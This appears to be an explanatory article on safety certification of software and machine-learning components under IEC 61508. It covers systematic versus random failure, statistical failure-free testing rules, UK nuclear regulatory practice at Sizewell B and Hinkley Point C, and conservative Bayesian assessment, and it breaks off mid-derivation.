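# Statistical Evidence and Systematic Capability of Machine-Learning Components in Safety Certification

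## What systematic capability means and why an average does not show it

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly, such as a valve that shuts when reactor pressure gets too high, a brake that stops a train before a red signal, or a sensor that halts a robot arm when somebody steps too close. The general standard for these systems is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 1998 and revised in 2010. Developers who follow it normally have to satisfy an assessor, an independent person or body that judges whether the safety evidence meets a standard or law.

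Machine learning fits this arrangement awkwardly. A learned component, such as a camera-based person detector, is a part of a system whose behaviour is fitted to data and then frozen before deployment. Its developer usually gives the assessor test results, such as an error rate over ten thousand images. That figure is average performance, a success or error rate over a whole test set or period of use, and it does not show how the component performs under any particular condition. Under IEC 61508, the assessor needs confidence that the component is sufficiently free of built-in faults, which the standard calls systematic capability. Test results can contribute to that confidence only as part of an argument.

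### Random and systematic failure

Suppose a chemical plant has a thousand identical pressure transmitters. Over the years, seals harden and solder joints crack, and now and then a transmitter stops working. Nobody can predict which one will fail or when, but the maintenance records show a fairly steady failure rate. These are random hardware failures. EEMUA's *Random Hardware Failure*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, defines them only as failures that occur at a random time and result from degradation in the hardware.

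Now suppose that the programmer who wrote the shutdown logic typed 110 bar where the specification had 100. Every unit with that software, including any new replacement, will always fail to trigger a shutdown at 105 bar. This is a systematic failure. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's dictionary, describes it as "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Repairing a unit leaves the cause in place, so somebody has to change the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation.

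The border between the two is not perfectly clean. Morgan (2018), in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, called the hardware definition incomplete and gave the case of stray photons that flip a bit in memory. Nothing in the chip has worn out there, yet few people would blame the design either. (Engineers working on driverless trains have a larger quarrel of this sort, over whether a neural network's errors may count as random failures.)

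The distinction matters because it determines which failures engineers can quantify. *Systematic Capability for Elements* (Reeve, 2014), a talk by a functional-safety consultant, gives the usual teaching that engineers can quantify hardware failures because they occur at predictable rates, but cannot do the same for systematic failures. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the part of the standard that contains the definitions, is slightly less strict. It states that the probability of systematic failures cannot "in general" be quantified, which leaves room for particular cases where it can.

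### Safety integrity levels

A safety function is one action that a safety system must perform, such as closing a valve at 100 bar. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for the risk reduction required of such functions, with SIL 4 the most demanding. Each level has a numerical target and a set of development measures.

The numerical target takes one of two forms. Some functions rarely have to act, an emergency shutdown for instance, and for these IEC limits the average probability of failure on demand: the chance that the function fails when the plant calls on it. For functions that act often or all the time, IEC limits the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. itemis, a software company, and PR electronics, an instrument maker, print the same figures:

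| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The columns agree quite well for a function that receives about one demand a year, though their values look far apart. A year has roughly 10⁴ hours, so if such a function fails one demand in ten, it fails about 10⁻⁵ times an hour.

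The lower limits in the SIL 4 row are also the strictest targets that IEC allows for a single safety system. A rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour amounts to one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of operation. IEC stops there because it considers these limits to be what engineers can currently achieve with relatively complex systems, though a simple system might do better.

A hardware engineer can work towards such a target by combining the failure rates of parts. itemis notes that the numbers apply to random hardware failures, so they do not cover a mistake like that of the programmer who typed 110. IEC concedes that nobody can in general quantify systematic failures, but it still lets a developer claim the numerical target for a safety function if the developer has met all the requirements in the standard. Those requirements come from industrial experience and judgement. So a developer who claims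 the SIL 3 target has typically followed the measures for SIL 3, and nobody has measured the failure rate of the software.

Civil aviation makes a similar distinction. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that aircraft hardware gets a numerical failure budget, while the guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and call for more rigorous development as the consequences of failure grow.

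### Systematic capability and the three routes to it

Systematic capability is the grade for this unmeasured part of the claim. Clause 3.5.9 of IEC 61508-4, which Reeve quotes, defines it as a measure, from SC 1 to SC 4, of "confidence that the systematic safety integrity of an element" meets a given SIL. An element is a part of a safety system, such as a sensor, and its systematic safety integrity is its resistance to dangerous systematic failures. The confidence applies only to one specified function of the element, and only as long as the user follows the instructions in the element's safety manual.

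Reeve's example is a temperature transmitter with the grade SC 2. Its function is to measure temperatures from 0 to 100 °C to within 2 °C and send the result as an electrical current. The grade means that this measurement is good enough for SIL 2 with respect to built-in faults, provided the user installs, operates and maintains the unit according to the manual. The grade does not apply if the user uses the unit to measure 150 °C.

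A sample data sheet for a position sensor, in the same talk, has both kinds of evidence on one page. The hardware entries are numerical and include an average probability of failure on demand of 9.4 × 10⁻³, just inside the SIL 2 band. Further down, the sheet lists "SC 2" and the route the manufacturer used to achieve it. The SC grade is not calculated from the hardware figure, so a better figure would not raise it.

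Clause 7.4.2.2 of IEC 61508-2 gives three routes to systematic capability. Route 1S is a set of prescribed development measures. The developer follows a lifecycle from requirements through design and integration to validation, checks each phase against a plan, and keeps records. At every phase the developer also applies techniques from the standard's tables, some to avoid introducing faults and some to control the effects of faults that are introduced anyway.

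Reeve reproduces a table of sixteen techniques for validating a safety system, including statistical testing and field experience. Project management and documentation are mandatory at every level, and IEC highly recommends functional testing at every level. Statistical testing has no recommendation at SIL 1 or SIL 2 and an ordinary recommendation at SIL 3 and SIL 4. Field experience has an ordinary recommendation up to SIL 3, but IEC recommends against it at SIL 4. Statistical evidence therefore already has a modest place in Route 1S, alongside a great deal of other work that it cannot replace.

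Route 2S is proof from earlier use, in which the developer argues from how reliably the element has performed its safety function so far. The record has to come from the same element doing the same job. This route seems natural for a learned component because it starts from observed performance, but retraining a network every few months in effect creates a new element each time, and it is not obvious how much of the old record still applies.

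Route 3S is for pre-existing software, which IEC defines as software that already exists and was not developed specifically for the current project. Its makers may or may not have followed the standard. A developer who wants to reuse it has to show compliance with a separate clause of IEC 61508-3, so the assessment takes place after the software has been developed. A neural network reused from an earlier product seems to fit this description.

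Whatever the route, somebody has to judge the result. Reeve acknowledges that assessing systematic capability takes "some qualitative judgements" and says that the person making them must be independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has been willing to rely on such judgements. In its draft guide *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022), the staff accept IEC 61508 certificates from accredited bodies as evidence that a commercial digital device is dependable enough for a nuclear plant. They reason that dependability is hard to verify by testing or inspection alone and depends heavily on the quality of the process that produced the device. The certifiers examine the hardware and software design, the manufacturing controls and the built-in fault detection, and analyse failure data from the field.

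There is some evidence that this works for conventional software. NEI (2021), the trade body of the US nuclear industry, reports that the research institute EPRI reviewed software platforms built to SC 3. Over more than 1.6 billion operating hours, the review found no sign of a software common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several redundant channels together. At 10⁻⁷ failures an hour, the upper limit of the SIL 3 band, about 160 failures would be expected in that time. This is a good result, but NEI was arguing in favour of the standard, and the review looked for only one type of failure and relied on operators to notice and report problems.

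According to Reeve, a combination of redundant elements can claim at most one grade more than its weakest member, however many members it has, and only if the developer can justify that they are sufficiently independent. Three SC 2 sensors can together reach SC 3, but ten can reach no higher. The rule is crude, but the reasoning is sound, because ten copies of the 110-bar software would all fail to respond at 105 bar.

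### Why a fixed network fails systematically

A neural network is a mathematical formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In training, an algorithm changes these numbers to reduce the network's errors on a collection of examples. Once the developer stops training and ships the network, the numbers no longer change.

Pai concludes from this that the errors are systematic. The network is a function *f*, and *g* is the true relation between inputs and correct answers, which nobody usually knows in full. The network returns the same *f*(*x*) every time it receives the input *x*, so its answer is always right if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) and always wrong otherwise. If an image of a pedestrian produces "no person" once, the identical image will produce "no person" every time, in every vehicle with the same network.

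This is the same kind of fault as the 110-bar fault, but its cause is in the data or the training instead of in a line of code. It can look random because real cameras never deliver exactly the same image twice. The network may detect a pedestrian in one frame, miss them in the next and then detect them again, as small changes in the pixels move the input in and out of a fixed region where the network is wrong.

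Systematic errors also make it wrong to multiply the probabilities of individual misses, as one can when errors are random and independent. If a detector missed each person with a probability of 0.1% per image, independently, it would miss the same person in three consecutive images once in a billion cases. But if it misses somebody because of how that person looks in that light, it will probably miss them in the next two images too, since those show the same person in the same light.

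Faults are harder to find in a network than in the shutdown logic, where a reviewer can compare the code with the specification and find 110 where 100 should be. A network has no such line to check. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, concludes that nobody can inspect a large model's internals to detect gaps and errors, and that the established safeguards against systematic failures do not generally suit technology that developers do not build from a specification. The data in effect serve as the specification, and the National Academies note that such a specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible combination of inputs.

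That is a serious obstacle to Route 1S as it stands. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft third edition of the definitions, begins to deal with the subject by adding artificial intelligence as a class of software technology.

### Where the failure probability comes from

A fault that always produces the same error can still have a failure probability, because the inputs that trigger it occur only some of the time. In the shutdown logic, if the pressure stops between 100 and 110 bar in one dangerous episode out of 500 and goes past 110 in the rest, the function fails in one demand out of 500. Its probability of failure on demand is therefore 0.002, and all the randomness in that figure comes from the plant rather than the software.

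Pai gives the general form for a fixed model:

**P(failure) = Σ 1(*x*) · Pr(*x*), summed over all inputs *x***

Here 1(*x*) equals 1 if the model answers *x* wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly, and Pr(*x*) is the probability that *x* occurs in use. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. The result is the share of wrong answers in an endless run of inputs drawn at random with these probabilities.

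The second factor is the operating profile, the distribution of inputs and situations that a component encounters in use. This profile depends on where the component is used rather than on the component itself, so a developer can give a detector's failure probability only for a certain kind of traffic, factory or hospital. That probability can change suddenly even if the software stays the same.

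Nobody can carry out the sum for a real camera, since there are far too many possible images. Testers instead draw a sample and count the errors. Another sample would have given a somewhat different count, so they should also report a confidence bound, which is a limit that the failure rate is unlikely to exceed, at a stated confidence level. Ten errors in 10,000 randomly drawn cases give an estimate of 0.1% and a 95% upper bound of about 0.17%. The bound holds only if the testers drew the cases independently from the operating profile. The National Academies remark that the assumptions behind such guarantees are violated in practice.

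The same committee compares an error rate of 5% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ that safety standards provide for, and considers the gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is errors per image and the second is dangerous failures per hour, and classifying ImageNet photographs is not a safety function. But the problem remains when both rates are expressed per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so even an error rate of 0.1% per image means 36 errors an hour. Most of them may be harmless, but that depends on which images the errors fall on, which an average does not show.

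### A detector that misses wheelchair users at dusk

Imagine a person detector for a vehicle that moves around a large site. The developer tests it on 10,000 different people, and it misses 10. The report to the assessor correctly states a miss rate of 0.1% and its confidence bound.

Somebody then looks at the ten misses and finds that every one was a wheelchair user at dusk. The test set had 50 such people. In that group the miss rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%, and among the other 9,950 people it is zero. Pai's sum, taken over groups instead of single images, gives back the average:

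**0.5% × 20% + 99.5% × 0% = 0.1%**

For a wheelchair user who crosses the site every evening, the relevant miss rate is 20% rather than the average of 0.1%. Its 95% upper bound is about 32%, because the estimate is based on only 50 people. If the same detector were installed at the entrance of a rehabilitation clinic in winter, where wheelchair users at dusk make up perhaps 5% of the people it must detect, the average miss rate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. The increase would come entirely from the change in operating profile, since the network and its mistakes would be the same.

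The numbers are invented, but errors do tend to cluster in this way. The National Academies explain that statistical learning reaches a low overall error rate partly by giving up performance on rare cases to improve it on common ones. Training data may also have gaps, and a network may learn to rely on something incidental. The committee's example is a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. So a system with a low average error rate can still have a high error rate in some uncommon condition, and the training method makes this more likely.

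The 20% miss rate for wheelchair users at dusk is itself an average, and it may conceal differences within that group. If all ten people who went undetected wore dark coats, the miss rate could be close to 100% for wheelchair users in dark coats at dusk and close to zero for the others. The developer could keep splitting the results until each group held a single person. Deciding where to stop requires knowledge of the task and of how the camera and the network behave, because the test counts alone are not enough to justify the choice.

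### What has to be shown beyond the average

Such reasons are usually set out in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. An average miss rate can be part of that evidence, but the safety case would need to establish much more to show that the detector has something like systematic capability.

The developer first has to know the conditions in which the detector fails. This means examining each error, as somebody did with the ten misses, and deliberately searching for failures in conditions such as low sun, rain on the lens, and people crouching or carrying large objects. This is the closest substitute for code review, which is not possible with a network. The search will never be complete, and an assessor can reasonably ask how the developer chose the conditions and what might be missing.

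Performance then has to be adequate in each relevant condition, with enough examples to support the claim. If the test set had included only five wheelchair users at dusk and the detector had found all five, the results would have shown no misses, but the 95% upper bound on the miss rate for that group would have been 45%. Bringing the bound down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 examples without a miss. With one such person in every 200, a tester sampling at random would need about 600,000 people to collect that many examples. In practice, testers have to seek out the rare conditions. A test set built this way no longer matches the operating profile, so they must weight each group by its real frequency before calculating any overall rate.

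A controlled development process is the part closest to Route 1S. For a learned component, it would have to cover the data as well as the code: who collected the images and for which conditions, who labelled them and who checked the labels, which version of the data produced which version of the network, and whether any test images leaked into training. The National Academies note that missing or badly placed labels damage performance. Many machine-learning projects also reuse data gathered for another purpose instead of collecting training data systematically. With such data, a developer can still measure average performance well enough but cannot explain why there should be no second group like the wheelchair users.

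Finally, the use has to match the test. Developers set limits on use by stating an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system should work, such as paved yards in daylight or dusk at up to 15 km/h. For a learned model, Pai treats this domain as a description of the possible inputs, and says that one key requirement in defining it is to specify carefully how often each input occurs. These frequencies are easy to neglect. The clinic entrance is well within a domain of paved yards at dusk, but the failure rate there is ten times the tested rate.

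Keeping the system inside its domain can also be difficult. The National Academies point out that a vehicle may need another learned component to recognise fog or failing light, and that component also makes errors. If it mistakes dark for dusk, the detector keeps operating in conditions it was never tested in, and nothing in the system detects that the test results no longer apply.

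## Statistical testing of conventional safety software

Safety assessors had to decide how much evidence a run of passed tests provides long before they were asked to assess neural networks. By the late 1980s, British engineers were planning to use software to shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The UK's nuclear safety regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has asked for statistical tests of such software ever since, but has never accepted them as sufficient.

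### The failure-free test rule

A safety function that acts only on demand has some probability of failure on demand, *p*. It passes a single test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A function that fails often will rarely pass a long run of tests, so a long run without failures is evidence that *p* is low.

To claim with confidence *C* that the failure probability is below *p*, the tester chooses *n* large enough that a function as bad as *p* would pass every test with a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

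(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the rule:

**n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)**

For *p* = 0.01 and 95% confidence, ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ −2.996 / −0.01005 ≈ 298.1, so the tester needs 299 tests.

| Claimed limit on failure probability | Tests at 50% confidence | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence |
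|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the number of tests required is close to 3/*p*, so a target ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more tests.

The shutdown logic in which someone had typed 110 bar instead of 100 had a failure probability of 0.002. It would pass 299 tests in a row about 55% of the time. The claim that its failure probability is below 0.01 would then be correct, but the tests would have missed the fault. A run of 2,995 tests would miss it only about 0.25% of the time.

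The 95% describes the test procedure. It is not the probability that this particular function meets its target, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the tests. (Bayesian methods bring in such beliefs, including those based on how the software was developed.)

A statistical claim can also allow for a failed test. With one failure allowed, a claim of 0.001 at 95% confidence takes about 4,740 tests instead of 2,995. Nuclear practice does not use this option. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the guide its inspectors use to judge safety cases, requires the developer to correct any failure and retest the corrected version, so the count of failure-free tests goes back to zero.

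### What the rule assumes

As with any confidence bound, the tests must be drawn from the operating profile. Real reactor accidents are too rare to sample, so testers have to simulate how pressures and temperatures change after a fault. REF 2021, the UK's national assessment of university research, describes work that made this practical. The researchers needed new random models of accident transients and new ways of defining tests, because existing software test methods did not sample at random. ONR warns that specifying the test profile and building the equipment that feeds in the signals take a significant portion of the effort.

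Independence is easy to lose. If a tester runs 300 different transients ten times each, with trivial variations, the software may respond in the same way to all ten versions. The 3,000 tests are then worth little more than 300 as evidence, and they support a claim nearer 0.01 than 0.001. ONR also insists that every test start with the system in an identical state, so that nothing left in memory by one test affects the next. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected the reliability an assessor could claim.

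Statistical testing also depends on judging each result correctly. The person or program that does this is called an oracle, and with thousands of tests it usually has to be a program. If its programmer works from a specification that wrongly gives 110 bar, the oracle will contain the same error as the shutdown logic, and every test will pass.

Finally, the software put into service must be the software that was tested, with the same settings. A patch may be harmless, but tests run before it are not evidence that it is.

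### Why testing cannot reach one failure in a billion hours

For a system that works continuously, testers count hours instead of demands. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λT), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ hours without a failure. For a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, that is three billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand test rigs running in parallel would need 342 years. Lowering the confidence to 50% reduces the total to 79,000 years, which is still impractical.

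Two papers from 1993 made this argument widely known. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also examined whether redundancy could solve the problem. If separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote, the combined failure rate could be very low, but only if the versions fail independently. Experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Showing that a particular set of versions fails independently enough to meet the required failure rate would take about as much testing as demonstrating that rate directly.

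Littlewood and Strigini argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that an assessor who has seen a program run for *t* hours without failure, and who knows almost nothing else about it, should give it roughly an even chance of surviving another *t* hours. An assessor who has seen a few thousand hours without failure could be nearly certain of a billion only if they were nearly certain beforehand. Good development practice and past experience can raise confidence, but they found no evidence strong enough to justify that near-certainty.

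Neither paper argues against modest claims. Demonstrating a failure probability of 0.0001 at 99% confidence requires 46,050 tests, which take 32 days at one minute per test.

### Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first British reactor with a computer-based primary protection system, which monitors the plant and shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. The government told Parliament that the primary system was designed to protect against all faults, and that there was a second system that did not use computers (Hansard, 1989). A minister later said that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not consent to the software being used until the operator had made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*).

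The protection as a whole could fail no more than once in ten million demands. ONR's guide gives the typical division as 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary, which multiply to 10⁻⁷. This multiplication is valid only if the two systems do not tend to fail on the same demands. The operator argued that the secondary system was simple hardware, which could hardly share a programming error with the primary. As a result, nobody had to prove a software failure probability of 10⁻⁷. The computer's 10⁻³ could be demonstrated by testing, since the rule requires 2,995 failure-free tests for 95% confidence, or 4,603 for 99%.

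*Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes the test programme. Dynamic testing means running the system on simulated plant signals and checking its responses. The tests, scheduled for the second half of 1992, used a representative set of the protection equipment and a test harness from Rolls-Royce and Associates. As another part of the safety demonstration, engineers compared the source code with the compiled code to catch errors introduced by the compiler.

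The regulator groups these kinds of evidence into two "legs". The first, production excellence, covers how the developer built the system: the standards, quality management, checks at each phase, and a test programme covering every function. The second, independent confidence building, is a thorough examination of the finished product by people independent of the supplier. Statistical testing usually falls under this second leg, along with source code analysis.

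A strong result in one leg may reduce what ONR expects from the other, but both have to be sound. If the independent examination finds a significant number of faults, the operator has to correct them, check whether the production process introduced similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent work on the corrected system. ONR thus treats a fault found in testing as information about the process that produced it, which a failure rate alone would not provide.

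Sizewell B began generating electricity in 1995, so the inspectorate did eventually accept the case.

### Five thousand tests or fifty thousand

EDF and its partner AREVA openly disagreed with the regulator, ONR, about the number of tests for the next British reactor design, the UK EPR, which EDF is building at Hinkley Point C. The companies proposed 5,000 statistical tests on the protection system's equipment and offered to investigate another 50,000 on a simulator as research. ONR replied in *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures* that it still expected 50,000 tests, and asked the companies to analyse how many were reasonably practicable. It also wanted the independent work done on the final version of the software.

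Under the rule, 5,000 tests without a failure support a failure probability of at most about 0.0009 at 99% confidence, and 50,000 support at most about 0.00009. The 5,000 tests the companies offered would have been enough for a claim of one in a thousand, while ONR's 50,000 fits a claim of one in ten thousand.

In ONR's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013), the inspector found the companies' later submissions sufficient to close the issue at the design stage, with more detail to follow for the site. By then the companies had also answered wider concerns about the design by lowering the reliability claims for the computer-based systems and adding a safety system without computers, much as at Sizewell B.

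The testing came much later. ONR (2024) inspected the protection system in Erlangen, Germany, where the supplier was running functional tests on version 1 of the software. Version 2 was effectively the software to be delivered to the site. Since ONR wants independent confidence building on the final software, passes on version 1 could not count towards a failure-free run for version 2.

### What statistical tests found in smaller devices

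Nuclear plants also contain many bought-in devices that contain software, such as relays and alarm units, whose makers did not always follow a nuclear standard. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) describes how EDF Energy tests these devices, especially when the integrity requirement is high or the development record has significant gaps.

Tests of the relays that protect gas circulator motors covered four operating situations, including start-up and loss of pressure with and without the electricity grid. The testers combined statistical tests with functional tests aimed at particular concerns. The results supported a failure probability below 0.01 with high confidence. The testing cost about £50,000 to £70,000 and took around two years, partly because of the pandemic.

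Another project tested a chain of two devices that warns of a structural break. A detector had to respond when the strain changed by more than 60 units over 7 seconds, and an annunciator then had to raise the alarm. Each device was already adequately qualified on its own, but their original integrity targets together did not meet the required 0.01. EDF had no facility for running many tests on the whole chain, so it gave each device a stricter target and tested each about 3,000 times. By the rule, 3,000 tests without a failure support 0.001 at 95% confidence for each device, which keeps the two together well within 0.01.

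At first, the detector gave no alarm for some changes just beyond the trip condition, because an undocumented feature rounded the time setting down to a multiple of 5 seconds. The 7-second setting had presumably become 5 seconds, so the detector could miss a change spread over the full 7. The failure was purely systematic, and randomly varying the test signals around the threshold revealed it. EDF changed the configuration and ran a completely new set of tests, with no failures.

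For a pressure relief controller, EDF solved the oracle problem by comparing the new controller with a mathematical model and with the obsolete controller it was to replace. These tests also revealed a configuration error. For some variable speed drives, EDF instead ran varied and realistic motor starts without claiming that they represented the operating profile. Kuball states that such testing gives only qualitative confidence, not a failure probability.

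The tests of the detector and the relief controller were as useful for finding faults as for estimating reliability. Testing can also reveal faults in a learned component, but its developer usually cannot correct them by changing one setting.

### The UK regulator's current position

ONR highly recommends statistical testing for demonstrating numerical reliability, whereas IEC 61508 only recommends it. Yet ONR says in its guide that the case for software should rest primarily on deterministic methods, such as code analysis and checks against the specification, with statistics in support. Nuclear regulators from several countries likewise state, in a common position published by ONR, that it is widely accepted that software assessment cannot be limited to testing the end product.

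The guide also limits what an operator may claim. Without a robust justification, ONR credits a computer-based system with a failure probability of about 0.3 per demand. With current techniques, the lowest failure probability it considers justifiable for any single computer-based safety system is 0.0001 per demand, and it expects SIL 4 development measures to support that claim. Where a plant needs more protection, ONR expects a simple hardware system alongside the computer-based one, because it considers the independence of two complex computer systems an open question despite significant research. It may accept two computer-based systems as a special case.

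ONR generally wants 95% to 99% confidence for these claims. It allows best estimates, at 50% confidence, in probabilistic models of whole-plant risk. At that level, about 7,000 tests are enough to support a failure probability of 0.0001. ONR also restricts statistical testing to systems that act on demand, which would exclude a learned component that steers continuously.

ONR is revising the underlying principles. Its consultation document proposes replacing the term "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems", so that the principles clearly include programmable chips (ONR, 2026). ONR expects the final version in December 2026 (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

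ONR states that its framework is technology-neutral and that AI is subject to the same principles as any other technology. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports on an exercise in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through two proposed uses of machine learning to interpret images. They found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with the existing rules. The report, which is not a formal regulatory position, also acknowledges that there are few operational examples, particularly where AI supports safety functions, and that experts may not agree on the appropriate methods of assurance.

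Equal treatment puts a learned component at a disadvantage. Its developer can run 46,050 tests as easily as anyone, perhaps more easily, but the production leg and the code analysis face the same obstacles as Route 1S. The trade magazine Operations Engineer reported discussions about using AI to assess the condition of plant structures, in which ONR again said that its guidance encourages a deterministic approach where reliability requirements are higher. ONR accepted that AI and plant data might give new insights to support a case.

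### Field experience, and two sceptical views

IEC 61508 applies similar statistics to software that already has an operating history. Route 2S is based on the standard's proven-in-use provisions, which require the developer to analyse any differences between the old and new conditions of use and to show that operators would have detected and reported failures. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 gives guidance on the calculation for pre-developed software. The calculation depends on the same conditions as statistical testing: inputs distributed as in operation, independent runs, a reliable way of detecting failures, and no failures observed.

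Demonstrating the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour at 95% confidence takes 30 million failure-free hours under the rule for continuous operation. A thousand installed units would reach that in about three and a half years if nobody updated the software. The 1.6 billion hours in EPRI's review of software platforms came from several platforms, so the total does not give a failure rate for any one of them. If all the hours had come from one product in one kind of use, with perfect reporting, they would support a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ an hour.

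Engineers still disagree about whether to rely on such calculations at all. Ladkin (2024) observes in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* that the techniques in IEC 61508 cannot handle machine-learning software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. He writes that statistical techniques could in theory fill the gap, but that their use for evaluating safety-related software is "controversial at time of writing".

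Civil aviation keeps failure probabilities out of its software guidance. The committee that wrote DO-178B, the 1992 version, considered setting numerical requirements but did not have enough confidence in the results of the available methods. DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B, also has no such requirements, though aviation's approach to learned components is still developing. Aviation differs from nuclear practice largely because of its targets. Aircraft functions whose failure would be catastrophic have to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which testing cannot demonstrate, whereas a nuclear licensee can claim one failure in a thousand or ten thousand demands for a reactor protection system and rely on separate hardware for the rest.

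### Combining sampling with analysis of the program

More recent work tries to reduce the number of tests by analysing the code. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) divides a program's possible inputs into regions. An automated solver can prove that the program always behaves correctly in some regions, so these need no tests. The method samples from the remaining regions and calculates a confidence interval for the overall failure rate.

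Their example is a small safety monitor that receives a whole number *x*, with low numbers much more common than high ones. A fault is possible only in the roughly 0.57% of runs where *x* is 50 or more, so more than 99% of ordinary random tests would use inputs that cannot cause a failure. The solver proves in one step that every input below 50 is safe, and all the tests can then use inputs of 50 or more.

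By the failure-free rule, if 2,995 tests within the uncertain region all pass, the failure probability there is below 0.001 at 95% confidence. Multiplying this by the region's share of 0.57% gives an overall limit of about 0.000006. Ordinary testing would need more than 500,000 failure-free runs to support the same claim. In Ray and Thakkar's experiments on programs with rare, concentrated failures, their tool DiSE needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling.

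The guarantee still depends on knowing the operating profile. DiSE also assumes that the input variables are independent, which the pixels of a camera image are not, and its solver handles only simple whole-number arithmetic. If the solver cannot resolve a region, the result remains valid, but the interval stays wide until sampling narrows it. For a large neural network, the solver would probably resolve very little, so narrowing the interval would rely almost entirely on sampling.

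## Combining development evidence with failure-free operation

The safety case at Sizewell B had two legs, production excellence and independent confidence building, but nobody quantified the confidence they gave together. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that the original target for the computer-based system was a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, and that nuclear experts could not agree whether the evidence supported it. A review of the plant then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because the secondary system could carry a stronger claim. The regulator accepted 10⁻³ based on the production process and the code analysis, and extensive statistical tests supported it only after licensing. It remained unclear how confident the assessors had been in either figure.

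Bishop and colleagues proposed a way to calculate such confidence, and later papers developed it under the name conservative Bayesian inference. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) states that regulators in several industries already accept Bayesian calculations for failures other than design faults. Applying them to software faults is more contentious.

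### Prior and posterior belief

A Bayesian assessor expresses uncertainty about the failure probability as a set of beliefs. The prior belief is what the assessor thinks before the tests, based on the development process, the code analysis and the record of similar products. The posterior belief is what the assessor should think after seeing the test results.

Suppose an assessor thinks a shutdown function is equally likely to be fault-free or to fail, on average, once in a thousand demands. The function then passes 1,000 tests. A fault-free function would certainly pass them all, while the faulty one would do so with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The odds that the function is fault-free therefore rise from 1 : 1 to 1 : 0.37, which is a probability of about 73%.

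Real assessors must consider more than two possibilities. A full calculation needs a prior probability for every range of values the failure probability might take, and hardly anyone could justify them all. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient distribution instead. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that this adds unsupported assumptions, and that the result depends heavily on them when few or no failures have been observed.

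### The least favourable prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, the probability θ that the failure probability is at most some small value *e*. For example, the assessor might be 90% confident that it is at most 0.0001. Infinitely many priors fit this belief, and the assessor uses the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim that the failure probability is at most a target *p*, where *p* is larger than *e*.

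For *n* failure-free demands, it is fairly easy to see which prior that is. The share θ lies somewhere between 0 and *e*. A component at *e* is the least likely of these to pass every test, so a run of passes supports it least, and the least favourable prior puts the whole share there. The remaining share, 1 − θ, goes just above *p*. A component there is bad enough to make the claim false, but it passes long runs more often than any worse component would. Bayes' theorem then gives the bound:

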